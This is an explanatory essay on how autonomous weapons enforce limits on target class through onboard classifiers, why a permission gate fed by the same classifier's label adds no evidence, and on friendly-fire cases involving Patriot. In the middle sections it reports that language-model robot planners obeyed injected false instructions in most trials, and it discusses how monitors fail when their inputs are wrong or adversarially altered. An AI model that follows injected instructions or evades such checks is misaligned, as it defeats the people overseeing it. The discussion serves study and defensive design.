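# Target-class limits on autonomous weapons when the weapon's own classifier enforces them

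## What a target-class limit is and how a weapon recognizes a target

A target-class limit is a condition in the authorization for an autonomous weapon that permits attacks only on a named type of object. Suppose a commander, who is the approving official, authorizes a drone carrying a warhead to circle over a marked stretch of countryside for two hours and attack "armored vehicles." The commander has decided the type of target, the area and the time window, but not which vehicle the drone will hit, on which road or at what minute, because nobody yet knows where the vehicles are. Software on the drone will select the vehicle by comparing sensor data with a pattern that its makers built in.

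Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a trend toward more types of target and more kinds of setting. No treaty on autonomous weapons restricts the types of target. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that a United Nations draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. In November, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument but not to negotiate one, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

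### What makes the weapon autonomous

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require it to select and engage targets, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Engaging a target means applying force to it, and the weapon must do both without human intervention after activation. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses almost exactly those terms. The ICRC's definition adds that, once a person has activated the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the strike. A drone that only steers itself does not qualify, and neither does a missile that locks on to a ship a person has already selected.

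Governments have taken the view that a machine still has a choice to make when people name only the class of target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons put on record in September 2026 the understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people name only a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. The case is different if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation of vehicles and send the weapon against it. Sari describes selection in the first case as shared, with a person picking the category and the machine finding a member of it.

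This rests on a simpler division among weapons, which Richard Moyes set out in *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organization that scrutinizes how states develop and use weapons. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", a place and time at which somebody has judged the intended target to be. Nothing inside the shell has to represent the target, whether it is a tank, a bridge or a radio mast. The judgment may be wrong, for instance because of bad intelligence, but a person has made it about a particular place.

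The drone attacks a type of target rather than a location. This is useful when the commander does not know where the target is, or when the target will move before a shell could land. Mines, some torpedoes and many missile defenses already work this way. Such a weapon must hold a definition of the target type, in terms its sensors can detect, before the mission begins. An artillery shell needs no such definition because the person aiming it knows what a tank is.

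### From sensor to strike

Suppose the drone carries an infrared camera. The camera produces a grid of numbers, higher for warm surfaces and lower for cool ones. A vehicle may appear as a patch of high numbers, but the software has not yet identified it as a vehicle.

The software uses these numbers to compute features, properties that help distinguish one kind of object from another, such as the ratio of a patch's length to its width or the position of the hottest spot. In older systems, engineers choose the features by hand. In a system that uses machine learning, people label a large number of images "tank", "truck" and so on. A training procedure then adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. This adjustment produces the features, and often no one can put them into words.

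The onboard classifier, the part of the software that assigns labels, turns the features into a score for each label on its list. One bright patch might receive 0.86 for "armored vehicle", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.03 for "car". A score of 0.86 means that 86 of every 100 such objects are armored vehicles only if somebody has tested the scores on known objects, in conditions like those of the mission, and confirmed that rate. People easily read the scores as probabilities even when nobody has done this. If the list contains only those three labels, the classifier will divide the score for a combine harvester among them.

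The software then compares the patch's score with a threshold, the score above which a label counts as a match. If the designers have set it at 0.80, the patch passes and takes the label "armored vehicle". The software then checks the remaining conditions, such as whether the object is inside the permitted area and whether the two hours are still running. If they hold, the drone dives without anyone looking at the picture first. Sari observes that in a weapon of this kind a positive match also serves as validation and approval of the target, so the software uses the same label to find the vehicle and to place it within the commander's limit.

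A weapon that targets radars follows the same steps as the drone, but it uses the frequency and timing of radio pulses instead of heat and shape.

The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an object outside the authorized class that the classifier labels as inside it, such as a tractor that scores 0.83 as an armored vehicle. A false negative is an object inside the class that the classifier fails to label as such, perhaps a tank under a tarpaulin. The difference matters to the commander because a false negative leaves a permitted target standing, while a false positive sends a warhead at something the authorization didn't cover.

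Raising the threshold reduces mistaken attacks on tractors but lets more tanks escape. At 0.95, the weapon would spare the tractor but also miss some of the tanks. As long as the scores of tanks and tractors overlap, no threshold eliminates both errors, and whoever sets it decides how much of each to accept. A commander who authorizes attacks on "armored vehicles" has not specified how much of each error is acceptable.

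How often a match is correct also depends on the base rate, the share of objects in the search area that belong to the authorized class. If that class is armored vehicles and three of the 300 vehicles in the area are armored, the base rate is one percent. Improving the software does not change the base rate. Even a mediocre classifier will be correct in nearly every match over a column of tanks, but over a busy market road, a larger share of the same classifier's matches will be wrong at the same settings because there are few tanks to find and far more harmless vehicles to mistake for them.

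### The target profile and the intended target set

Two terms from Moyes's 2019 paper relate the drone's classifier to the commander's limit. A weapon's target profile is the set of conditions under which it will apply force, and its intended target set is the set of objects people mean it to attack. The drone's target profile includes every sensor reading that raises the "armored vehicle" score above the threshold, whatever object produced it. In Moyes's words, such a weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

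Landmines show the difference between a weapon's intended targets and its target profile. A typical anti-personnel mine contains a spring, and the mine explodes when a weight of more than about 10 kilograms compresses it. Its intended targets are enemy soldiers, but its profile is anything above that weight, including farmers, most children, cattle and cars. An anti-vehicle mine might need about 150 kilograms. Moyes offers both figures only as indications, since real fuzes vary, but the heavier setting clearly yields a smaller profile because fewer things weigh that much. It still does not distinguish an army truck from a bus. The sensor registers only pressure, so a designer can define the target only by pressure, and adjusting the spring cannot limit the mine to enemies.

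(Experts disagree on whether a mine is an autonomous weapon at all. The ICRC counts it as an unsophisticated one. Sari places it outside the category, on the ground that a mine reacts to whatever disturbs it and makes no choice among candidates, and notes that the UN group has left mines to a separate set of rules. The example works either way.)

A weapon's target profile may not fully match the set of targets people intend it to strike. The weapon can then strike unintended victims that fit the profile and miss intended targets that don't. Some weapons have profiles that closely match the intended set, such as a system Moyes mentions that responds to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. But a very narrow profile will miss a real target whose signal differs slightly from the stored one.

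Moyes's second example is closer to the two-hour mission. A commander intends to attack enemy armored vehicles with a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. Civilian cars and trucks have hot engines too, so on a shared road they also fit the profile. If the weapon destroys a delivery van, it has not malfunctioned, because the van met its conditions for a target. If the weapon carries a single warhead, each van in the area also lowers the chance that it will hit a tank. With one tank and nine vans on the road, and a weapon equally likely to strike any of them, the chance of hitting a van is nine in ten.

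The same example shows how a test can mislead. Engineers could try the heat-seeking weapon on a row of armored vehicles, see it find every one, and tell the commander that it targets armored vehicles. Their observations would be accurate, but Moyes objects that such a test doesn't show what else will set the weapon off, which is what the commander most needs to know.

A modern image classifier recognizes targets much better than a landmine's spring or a heat seeker does, and can often tell a tank from a van. Some governments argue that more advanced target profiles will make weapons more precise and so spare civilians. They have a point insofar as a better classifier brings what the weapon recognizes closer to what it is meant to hit. In the podcast discussion *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Elizabeth Minor answers that the harm to civilians depends on how armed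 forces use a weapon, often more than on its technical qualities. Classifiers are also harder to understand, because nobody can read a trained classifier the way they can read a landmine's trigger condition, such as "more than 10 kilograms", and think of things that would meet it. Moyes (2019) warns that people may be unable to find out which characteristics trigger recognition, and that the objects a classifier wrongly matches may not look anything like the target to a human eye.

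The commander's own phrase is also inexact. Armored ambulances and the armored vans that collect cash from banks are armored vehicles, but the commander presumably does not mean to target them. Even a classifier that applied the dictionary meaning of "armored vehicle" perfectly would therefore include unintended targets, unless someone had anticipated these exceptions and defined them by features a sensor can detect.

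The commander is unlikely to set the target profile. In the podcast, Moyes explains that developers do this while designing the weapon, when they ask which signals could represent a tank, and that the weapon then applies the profile in the field. Moyes calls the profile a "bundle of assumptions" about the outside world. For the drone, the classifier's designers, in a company or in the armed forces, make these assumptions when they choose the labels, the training images, the threshold and any later updates. They may finish years before the mission and never hear of the place where it happens. Moyes expects a commander to understand what will fall within the profile, including things that nobody wants to hit, but not to know the sensor values.

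The official signs an authorization to attack "armored vehicles," but the weapon applies a pattern that somebody else made. What counts as an armored vehicle on that road during those two hours therefore depends on choices that the official did not make and may be unable to inspect. It remains to be settled how much of the limit the official still sets and how much the classifier's designers have already set.

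## Why the classifier ends up checking itself

On the drone in the earlier example, a single label from the onboard classifier both selects a vehicle and places it within the commander's limit. Engineers could separate these two jobs by putting a small component, a gate, between the targeting software and the warhead to compare every proposed target with the authorization before anything fires. They know how to build such gates well, and a gate does stop several things a commander would want stopped. But it can't catch the classifier's mistakes if the classifier's label is its only information about the target.

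### One engagement, step by step

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, worked out a way to make the limits of a mission binding on robots that take their plans from a language model. Their main example is a hospital robot that delivers medicine. A person signs a structured description of the mission, and a gate checks each action against it before the robot moves. On the drone, the same parts would work like this:

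1. Software turns the commander's order into fields: which drone, which action, which class of object, which area, until what time. The commander confirms the fields and signs them with a secret key.
2. The drone verifies the signature and checks that the authorization names this drone and has not expired.
3. The camera passes over a field, and the classifier labels a warm patch "armored vehicle".
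4. The targeting software proposes an attack on the patch.
5. The gate compares the proposal with every field. "Armored vehicle" is on the permitted list, the patch lies inside the area, and forty minutes remain.
6. The drone dives.

If the warm patch is the tractor that scored 0.83, the drone has destroyed a tractor under a valid authorization to attack armored vehicles. The only error was in the label, which the gate relied on.

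The signature could not have helped. Digital signing software computes a number from the exact text and the commander's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits the text, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody with the commander's key approved this text and that nobody has altered it since. It can't contain information about the tractor, because the commander signed before any vehicle came into view.

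Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of forging a signature is small enough to ignore. Their proofs don't cover errors of perception, which somebody has to measure separately. They point out that a robot with an unforgeable mission can still fail because its software confused two rooms. A signature also doesn't show that the mission was well written. If the permitted class is too broad, the gate will enforce that broad class.

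The commander thinks in terms of armored vehicles, but the classifier may have been built with the labels "tank", "troop carrier", "self-propelled gun" and "truck", so the first step also requires someone to decide which of these labels the permission covers. The signature protects the resulting list, but the classifier's training determines what each label means. If a software update changes what the classifier calls a troop carrier, the set of things the drone may attack changes even though the signed list stays the same.

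### The argument in symbols

Let A be the intended target set. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives to an object x, or "no match" if no score passes the threshold. Let L be the set of labels the authorization permits.

The official wants the weapon to fire only if x is in A. The gate has no access to A, which exists in the official's head and perhaps in a written order. It can instead enforce the rule that the weapon fires only if f(x) is in L, which is the weapon's target profile in symbols. The two rules agree on every object only if the classifier gives permitted labels to all the objects in A and to nothing else.

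The gate can be wrong, and it also adds nothing if the targeting software proposes an object only when f(x) is in L, as the drone's software does. The gate then tests the same condition again, so it passes every proposal.

A check supplies evidence about an object only if its result would tend to differ depending on what the object is. A metal detector is evidence about a suitcase because it beeps more often for suitcases with knives in them. The gate passes a proposed tank with probability 1, and it passes a proposed tractor with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the object is a real target is therefore the same before and after the check:

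P(x is in A, given that the software proposed x and the gate passed it) = P(x is in A, given that the software proposed x)

If the software proposes 20 objects over several missions and 15 of them are vehicles the commander meant, the gate passes all 20, and the share of intended targets stays at 15 in 20. A log entry of "20 of 20 targets verified against the authorization" would be accurate, but it would be no evidence that the other five objects were armored.

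Having the targeting software propose every object it sees, and leaving the selection to the gate, would not change which objects get through. If the camera picks up 300 objects and 20 of them carry permitted labels, the gate rejects 280, but it passes the same 20 as when the software made the selection, including the same five mislabeled ones. The gate's verdict depends on the object only through f(x), so it adds no information about the object for anyone who already has the label.

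Adding more checks doesn't help if they all rely on the same classifier's label. Suppose two checks each let a tractor through one time in 20. If they err independently, a tractor passes both one time in 400, but if the second check reads the label that the first one produced, a tractor still passes both one time in 20. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point about safety monitors for robots, warning that a monitor has to be independent of the model it checks because otherwise both can share the same corrupted picture of the world. Whether a second sensor or a second model is independent enough to help has to be tested.

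More elaborate rules do not close the gap. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), a design for coordinating military devices with language models, includes machine-checked rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and another requires the system to identify unknown vehicles before it escalates. A program can apply either rule only after something else has decided what the sensors show.

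### What computer security asks of a gate

Computer security has a well-developed theory of gates, which raises the question of whether a gate built to that standard would escape the argument. The standard goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might write programs to get at files they were not cleared to see. James Anderson's panel proposed a single mechanism, called a reference monitor, that would check every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a table of who may do what.

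The panel set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, and the system must invoke it every time. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise there is no basis for certifying that it works.

A label gate can meet all three. Engineers can put it on its own chip, out of reach of the targeting software, and wire the firing circuit so that no current flows without the gate's approval. Comparing a label with a short list also takes very little code. *AEROS* (2026), an architecture for general-purpose robots, uses a similar rule-based permission check. Its developers tested the check with 18 kinds of request, 100 times each, including requests for a blocked tool such as a knife. It blocked every invalid request and admitted every valid one, in under a hundredth of a millisecond each. The developers add that the perfect score follows from the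 way they wrote the rules, and that the 1,800 trials only confirm that they programmed the rules correctly.

A gate that meets Anderson's requirements will therefore always apply the permission to the label it receives, but that label may be wrong, because the requirements cover the mechanism and not the accuracy of its inputs. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk actions by AI systems, makes a similar distinction. It says that the reference monitor defines where enforcement must sit and what structural properties it needs, but not necessarily what evidence a decision requires.

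Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor assumes the system has positively identified every user at all times and that the hardware works. Files and programs must have identities too. On a computer that is a modest assumption, because the operating system names each file, and a request for one file can hardly be mistaken for a request for another. A vehicle in a field has no such name, so the classifier has to infer its identity from heat and shape. That inference serves the same purpose as logging in on a shared computer. If the login system mistook a visitor for a general, the reference monitor would work exactly as designed and still give the visitor access to the general's files.

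If the designers widen the boundary to make the classifier part of the gate, the gate fails the third requirement because it can no longer be analyzed and tested completely. Anderson considered a similar move for a Honeywell operating system of the time, which suspended its own memory checks while it acted on a user's behalf. Anderson's answer to anyone who called the whole operating system the checking mechanism was that its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze and test completely. An image classifier fails the same requirement because people can't interpret its internal numbers. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe what they call the dependability perspective, according to which nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built by machine-learned perception.

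Safety engineers usually respond by keeping learned software out of the guard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that takes readings from a sensor that uses machine learning but has no machine learning in its guards, since that might make their behavior impossible to verify. This would be a sensible design for a target-class gate too, but it moves the uncertainty to the sensor. Somebody still has to make a separate case that the sensor's readings are good enough for the guard to act on.

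Tamper-proofing has a similar gap, because an opponent can alter the gate's input without touching the gate, by changing how a vehicle looks to the camera. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which is about mobile phone networks rather than weapons, notes that existing guarantees for such monitors assume their input errors are either zero or random. Engineers can at least calculate how often a monitor will fail when the errors are random, but an adversary who chooses the errors can make a monitor with a good record fail abruptly.

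### What the limit still achieves

A target-class limit can still be useful. The argument that the gate adds nothing depends on the targeting software proposing only objects with permitted labels. The software may behave in ways its designers didn't intend, or someone may modify it.

The limit's most obvious benefit is that it excludes objects of other classes when the classifier labels them correctly. Suppose the drone's software can recognize trucks, artillery and radars as well as armored vehicles, because last week's mission was against artillery. This week's authorization covers only armored vehicles. The drone will not attack a truck that the classifier labels "truck", even if a setting left over from last week leads the targeting software to propose it. With a decent classifier, the limit protects most of the other objects in the area.

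The limit also prevents anyone from widening the mission in flight by sending the drone a new instruction, because the gate accepts changes only with a valid signature. Chepuri and Srivastava tested this part of their design in 240 trials by feeding false instructions to two language models that were planning robot missions. The models followed the false instruction in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting unauthorized actions. The tests involved no physical robot, and the gate was comparing proposed plans with signed fields, which a fixed rule can do perfectly. Still, the result shows the division of labor between planner and gate at its best. The planner's unreliability didn't matter because the gate could detect the deviation without relying on the planner.

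Their design achieves this partly by recording where each piece of information came from. Text that the robot's camera reads off a sign can inform the plan but can't change the destination, because only the operator or a supervisor may do that. A similar rule on the drone would stop a message on a captured radio from adding "trucks" to the list. Chepuri and Srivastava note that a record of where a value entered the system doesn't show whether the value is true. A label from the drone's own classifier would have a trusted origin even when it was wrong.

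Finally, the gate can leave a record. *KNOX* (2026) uses secure hardware to supervise generative AI models. When its rules require a judgment that no simple test can settle, the hardware signs a statement of which judge decided, what the judge was shown and what it answered. An outsider can then confirm that the judge gave that answer on that input, but whether the answer was right remains an empirical question about the judge. After the strike on the tractor, a similar record could let investigators establish which version of the classifier had produced the label, from which image, and under whose authorization. They would know where to look for the fault, but the record would not have prevented the strike.

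Limits on time and place are better protected from classifier errors than the limit on target class, because their inputs come from other instruments. The gate reads the time from a clock and calculates an object's position from the drone's navigation system and the camera angle, without using the class label. These instruments can also fail. An opponent can jam or imitate satellite navigation signals, and Chepuri and Srivastava list the clock and the software that estimates the robot's state among the components that must work correctly for their guarantees to hold. But mistaking a tractor for a tank doesn't affect the time or position readings. If the classifier would mislabel twelve tractors in the district, and ten of them are outside the permitted area, the area limit protects those ten however high they score.

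The full rule is to fire only if f(x) is in L, x lies inside the area, and time remains. The last two conditions can prevent firing when the classifier is wrong, as a check on the classifier should. Inside the area, they don't help distinguish tanks from tractors. But they let the official choose which objects the classifier will be applied to, using evidence the drone doesn't have, such as reports that the farmers left a week ago. This is why Article 36 suggests that a weapon with a cruder target profile may need stricter controls on where it operates.

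Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers' attention has drifted from the safe use of AI to safe AI and should shift back. Limits of time and place belong to safe use, because they cap the damage a bad classifier can do without requiring anyone to show that the classifier is good. A limit on target class is only as good as the classifier that enforces it, even though it is listed alongside the limits of time and place.

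### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) take the idea of a signed mission much further in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a combined legal and technical system for governing AI agents of all kinds, from purchasing software to drones. They worry that nobody can readily establish on whose behalf an AI agent acted and with what authority. Their paper, dated November 2026, devotes several pages to defense.

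It begins with a register, where each AI system has an entry that ties it to an identified legal person, which for a military drone would be the defense department. A cryptographic fingerprint binds the entry to the state of the system, including its model, though how strictly it does so can vary. If somebody retrains the software without permission, the next verification should detect the change, and the system can lose its authority. This would address one of the problems above, a software update that quietly changes what a permitted label means.

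A planner then writes the mission plan in the ordinary format of a military order and adds what the paper calls programmable clauses. Each clause pairs a paragraph of the order with a fixed rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. When the responsible officer approves the plan, that approval also serves as a signature and gives the plan legal effect, and the register records the officer as the person who set the plan's scope.

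Before launch, a server loads a dedicated chip on the device with the clauses that must work without a radio link. A component called the legal interlock tests each act against these clauses before the device carries it out. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward the question to the server. The interlock has no authority beyond applying the clauses. Its rule engine always gives the same verdict for the same clause and input, so an investigator can replay any decision afterward.

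The worked example is a fictional rescue exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an unmanned aircraft searches for people in mountains where it is likely to lose contact. The aircraft checks each maneuver against four clauses that run on its chip and refuses any maneuver outside them, whether or not the link is up. When contact returns, it sends its records to the server, which checks them against two more clauses. If headquarters has canceled the mission in the meantime, the cancellation takes effect when it reaches the aircraft. If contact never returns, the authority lapses at the limits set in the plan.

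For weapons, Blycha and colleagues envisage clauses that fix a mission's area, period and target classes, with an interlock that blocks any engagement outside those limits. They say they are leaving lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper, so it would be unfair to fault them for not solving target recognition here. But their design is detailed enough to ask where the facts about the target would come from.

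The interlock decides whether to allow or deny by applying clauses to "recorded inputs". For a clause about area or time, the input is a position or a clock reading, but for a clause about target class, it must be a statement of what the object is, such as an armored vehicle. On a drone that is out of contact, the obvious source of that statement is the onboard classifier. The interlock is then a label gate that relies on the classifier's own label, though it has a much stronger legal basis than most label gates.

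The architecture's check on sensor data does not avoid this result. The interlock can refuse data whose origin or digital fingerprint fails verification, and the paper presents this as a response to the duty to verify that a target is military. The check would catch a forged image, but the drone's image of the tractor is genuine, unaltered and from the right camera, so it would pass.

The architecture also lets the parties name an evaluator in advance for questions that a fixed rule can't settle. The evaluator can be a human reviewer, a specified model, or a mix of the two. A human reviewer couldn't see the picture, because the drone has lost its link. A model could run on board, but it would be doing a classifier's job, and the commander would need to know whether it makes the same mistakes as the first classifier.

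Another clause requires two approvals, so force goes ahead only if separate interlocks, such as a commander's and a legal officer's, both reach an allow verdict. This would stop one compromised component or one rogue officer from authorizing an attack alone. But if both interlocks apply the same target-class limit to the same label, both will allow an attack on a tractor that the classifier has mislabeled as a permitted target. The second approval adds evidence about the target only if someone involved in it checks something other than the label. If the two officers inspect the image themselves, they may well spot the tractor, but then people are approving the individual target and the weapon is no longer choosing it alone.

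Blycha and colleagues specify that a learned component can never turn a deny into an allow. It can only make the outcome stricter, by denying an act, escalating it or requiring a further approval. This rule works well for software that monitors another system, because the software's errors can then only make the system too cautious. A target classifier can bypass the rule without breaking it, because the interlock treats the classifier's label as a fact and applies the clause to it. If the interlock would deny an attack on a target labeled "tractor" but allows it when the label is "armored vehicle", the classifier has in effect turned a deny into an allow before the rule applies.

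The paper's general account of safety, which relies on layers of safeguards, points to the same difficulty. The paper notes that if the layers fail independently, the chance of a bad act passing all of them is the product of its chances of passing each one. Correlated failures erode this benefit, so the paper recommends building the layers from different mechanisms, models and organizations. Clauses that all take the target's class from one classifier will all have the wrong class whenever that classifier is wrong. The paper leaves the commander and the legal officer to judge whether an attack distinguishes military targets from civilians, and lists a formal threat model among its open questions. To extend the architecture to lethal weapons, its designers will have to specify what supplies the target's class to the clause, and how often that source is wrong when the onboard classifier is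 also wrong.

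## Weapons already limited to radar emitters or armored vehicles

Armed forces used weapons limited to one class of target for decades before drones carried trained image classifiers. The makers of those weapons also had to choose a signal that a sensor can detect, such as a radio pulse or engine heat, to stand in for the class, and other objects can produce the same signal.

### Radar emitters

A radar finds aircraft by transmitting radio pulses and timing the echoes, and a suitable receiver can detect those pulses from far away. An anti-radiation missile carries such a receiver in its nose, measures the direction of the pulses and steers toward their source. The receiver also measures the pulses' frequency, length and spacing. These differ between models of radar, so armed forces record them and store them in the weapon as a library. The weapon treats a signal close enough to a stored entry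 as coming from an enemy air-defense radar.

At best, matching a radar signal to a stored entry identifies the transmitter's model but not its owner, so the missile can't distinguish between two armies that use the same radar. If the entry specifies little more than a frequency band, a ship's navigation radar in that band may also match. The missile may also miss a real target whose crew has switched the radar off.

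A weapon's range of possible targets depends on how long and how far it can search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the American HARM, an anti-radiation missile that flies for about four and a half minutes and covers about 55 miles, with the Israeli Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles. A pilot who fires a HARM usually has a recent idea of what is transmitting and where, but a Harpy can find a radar that was switched on or driven into the area after launch.

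The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it fully autonomous. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, trace its generation of weapons to the 1980s and early 1990s, when they were designed to hit air-defense radars that an attacker knew were present but that might have moved. Such an attacker already knows a good deal, including whose radars they are. IAI now advertises that users can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. The less users know about an area, the more they rely on the weapon's library of radar signals to keep it from attacking the wrong transmitter.

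Still, unlike the drone in the earlier example, the original Harpy cannot home in on a bus because of a software error about the shape of buses. A bus emits no radar pulses for the Harpy's receiver to detect, so the choice of sensor enforces much of the limit before any software compares anything. That protection shrinks when a maker adds another sensor. According to IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), the newer Mini Harpy combines the radar receiver with a daylight and infrared camera, can strike both emitting and non-emitting targets, and can automatically search for and engage targets "of all types." Because the camera can also detect buses, a commander who wants the Mini Harpy to attack only radars has to rely on its settings and software.

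### Armored vehicles

A tank need not transmit anything, so a weapon meant for armor has to infer the class from heat, shape or reflected radio waves.

Sensor-fuzed munitions check for armored vehicles in the last seconds of flight. The American CBU-105 is a bomb that opens in the air and releases ten cylinders, each of which throws out four disc-shaped warheads. As a warhead spins over the ground, an infrared sensor measures heat and a laser measures height. The warhead treats a warm patch with the raised outline of a vehicle as an armored vehicle and fires a slug of metal down through the roof. A truck or bus with a warm engine can produce much the same readings. The choice of where to drop the bomb is mostly what protects these vehicles, since each warhead can examine only a small patch of ground before it lands or destroys itself.

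The British Brimstone missile makes a finer distinction. Its original version transmits short radar pulses at millimeter wavelengths and measures the pattern of echoes, which depends on an object's size, shape and surfaces. The missile compares this pattern with stored signatures of armored vehicles and rejects objects that don't fit, such as cars, buses and buildings. The aircrew can also set it to start searching only after it has passed a given point, for instance to avoid searching over friendly troops, or to accept targets only inside a set area. If it finds no match there, it destroys itself.

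Friendly tanks have the same kind of radar echo as enemy tanks, and a burned-out tank or a large construction machine may resemble a working tank. The Royal Air Force found the radar version of the missile awkward to use in Afghanistan, where the force's rules required a person to pick out the individual target. In 2008 the manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser seeker so that someone could mark the object the missile should hit. The person aiming the laser decides whether that object is a legitimate target, so the limit no longer depends only on the stored signature.

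### Following and finding in Ukraine

Many small attack drones in Ukraine use machine vision to follow a vehicle that the pilot has identified on live video and marked on the screen. Radio jamming often cuts the link during the final approach, so the software saves the marked patch of the picture, looks for the most similar patch in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the center. The software doesn't need to classify the object, and would follow anything else the pilot marked just as readily. It usually fails by losing the vehicle behind smoke or jumping to a similar one beside it.

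Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, put the success rate of drone attacks at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. Those figures are about following a chosen target and reaching it, so they are not evidence that a drone can be trusted to choose one, although both abilities are called AI targeting.

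To find a tank, a drone needs a classifier, which compares the brightness and color, or heat, measured by the camera with a pattern learned from labeled pictures. In some systems, the software draws a box around each likely target and a pilot selects one. If the drone instead attacks the software's best match without a person choosing it, it works like the drone in the earlier example. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, searches for and selects targets by itself. It is easier to establish from captured parts whether a drone has the software and computing power to do this than how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

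Even a classifier that recognized every tank correctly could select a friendly one on this front, because both armies use tanks of Soviet design, some of them the same model. Both also drive ordinary vans and pickup trucks, so widening the class from tanks to military vehicles would put many similar civilian vehicles at risk of attack. Bode and Watts add that weapons which depend on training data may work reliably only in surroundings that match it. A classifier trained on summer photographs of intact tanks may recognize them less reliably when they are covered in snow, netting or welded cages, even if no one is trying to deceive the software.

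### An American missile and an American radar

Two incidents early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how a target class can include objects that nobody meant to attack. Both involved Patriot, a US Army air-defense system that combines a radar, a control station and interceptor missiles.

On March 24, a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to a US Central Command spokesman quoted in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, later concluded that the F-16 had fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system." In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing defended the pilot,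 who may have known only that a missile radar on the ground was tracking the plane.

The missile worked as designed when it homed in on the Patriot's radar. The intended targets were Iraqi air defenses, but the class "radar emitter" covers any country's radar. A library restricted to Iraqi models might have excluded the Patriot, though a pilot who expects an incoming missile within seconds has good reason to shoot at whatever is transmitting. The error began with the pilot, who misjudged whose radar it was and chose to fire. The missile's own test could not correct that error because the Patriot passed it.

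### A British aircraft in the class of missiles

A day and a half earlier, another Patriot crew had made the opposite mistake, taking a friendly aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. In IFF, a ground station sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. The Tornado didn't answer, and its path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation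 missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated such a missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense.

The board found that the computer's criteria were "very broad" because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. In Moyes's terms, the target profile covered anything that flew like any of those missiles, while the intended target set was the few that Iraq might fire. The descending Tornado matched the profile but was not in the intended target set. The board counted the broad criteria among the causes of the accident.

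The ministry's summary does not identify who chose the criteria. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes them as pre-programmed and suggests they were broad because the Army stations Patriots around the world, and each has to recognize many kinds of missile. But McCarthy also found that the people in Kuwait could have narrowed them. Battalion headquarters had no data link to the battery, but it could have sent instructions by voice through a neighboring unit, and the crew could then have typed in tighter criteria. Headquarters sent no such instructions. On this account, the breadth came from a general-purpose default that the field units left in place, which makes it harder to attribute to the designers alone.

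The board also listed factors other than the broad criteria. The Tornado's IFF transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The board concluded that a reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder that had lost all power might not have answered in either mode.

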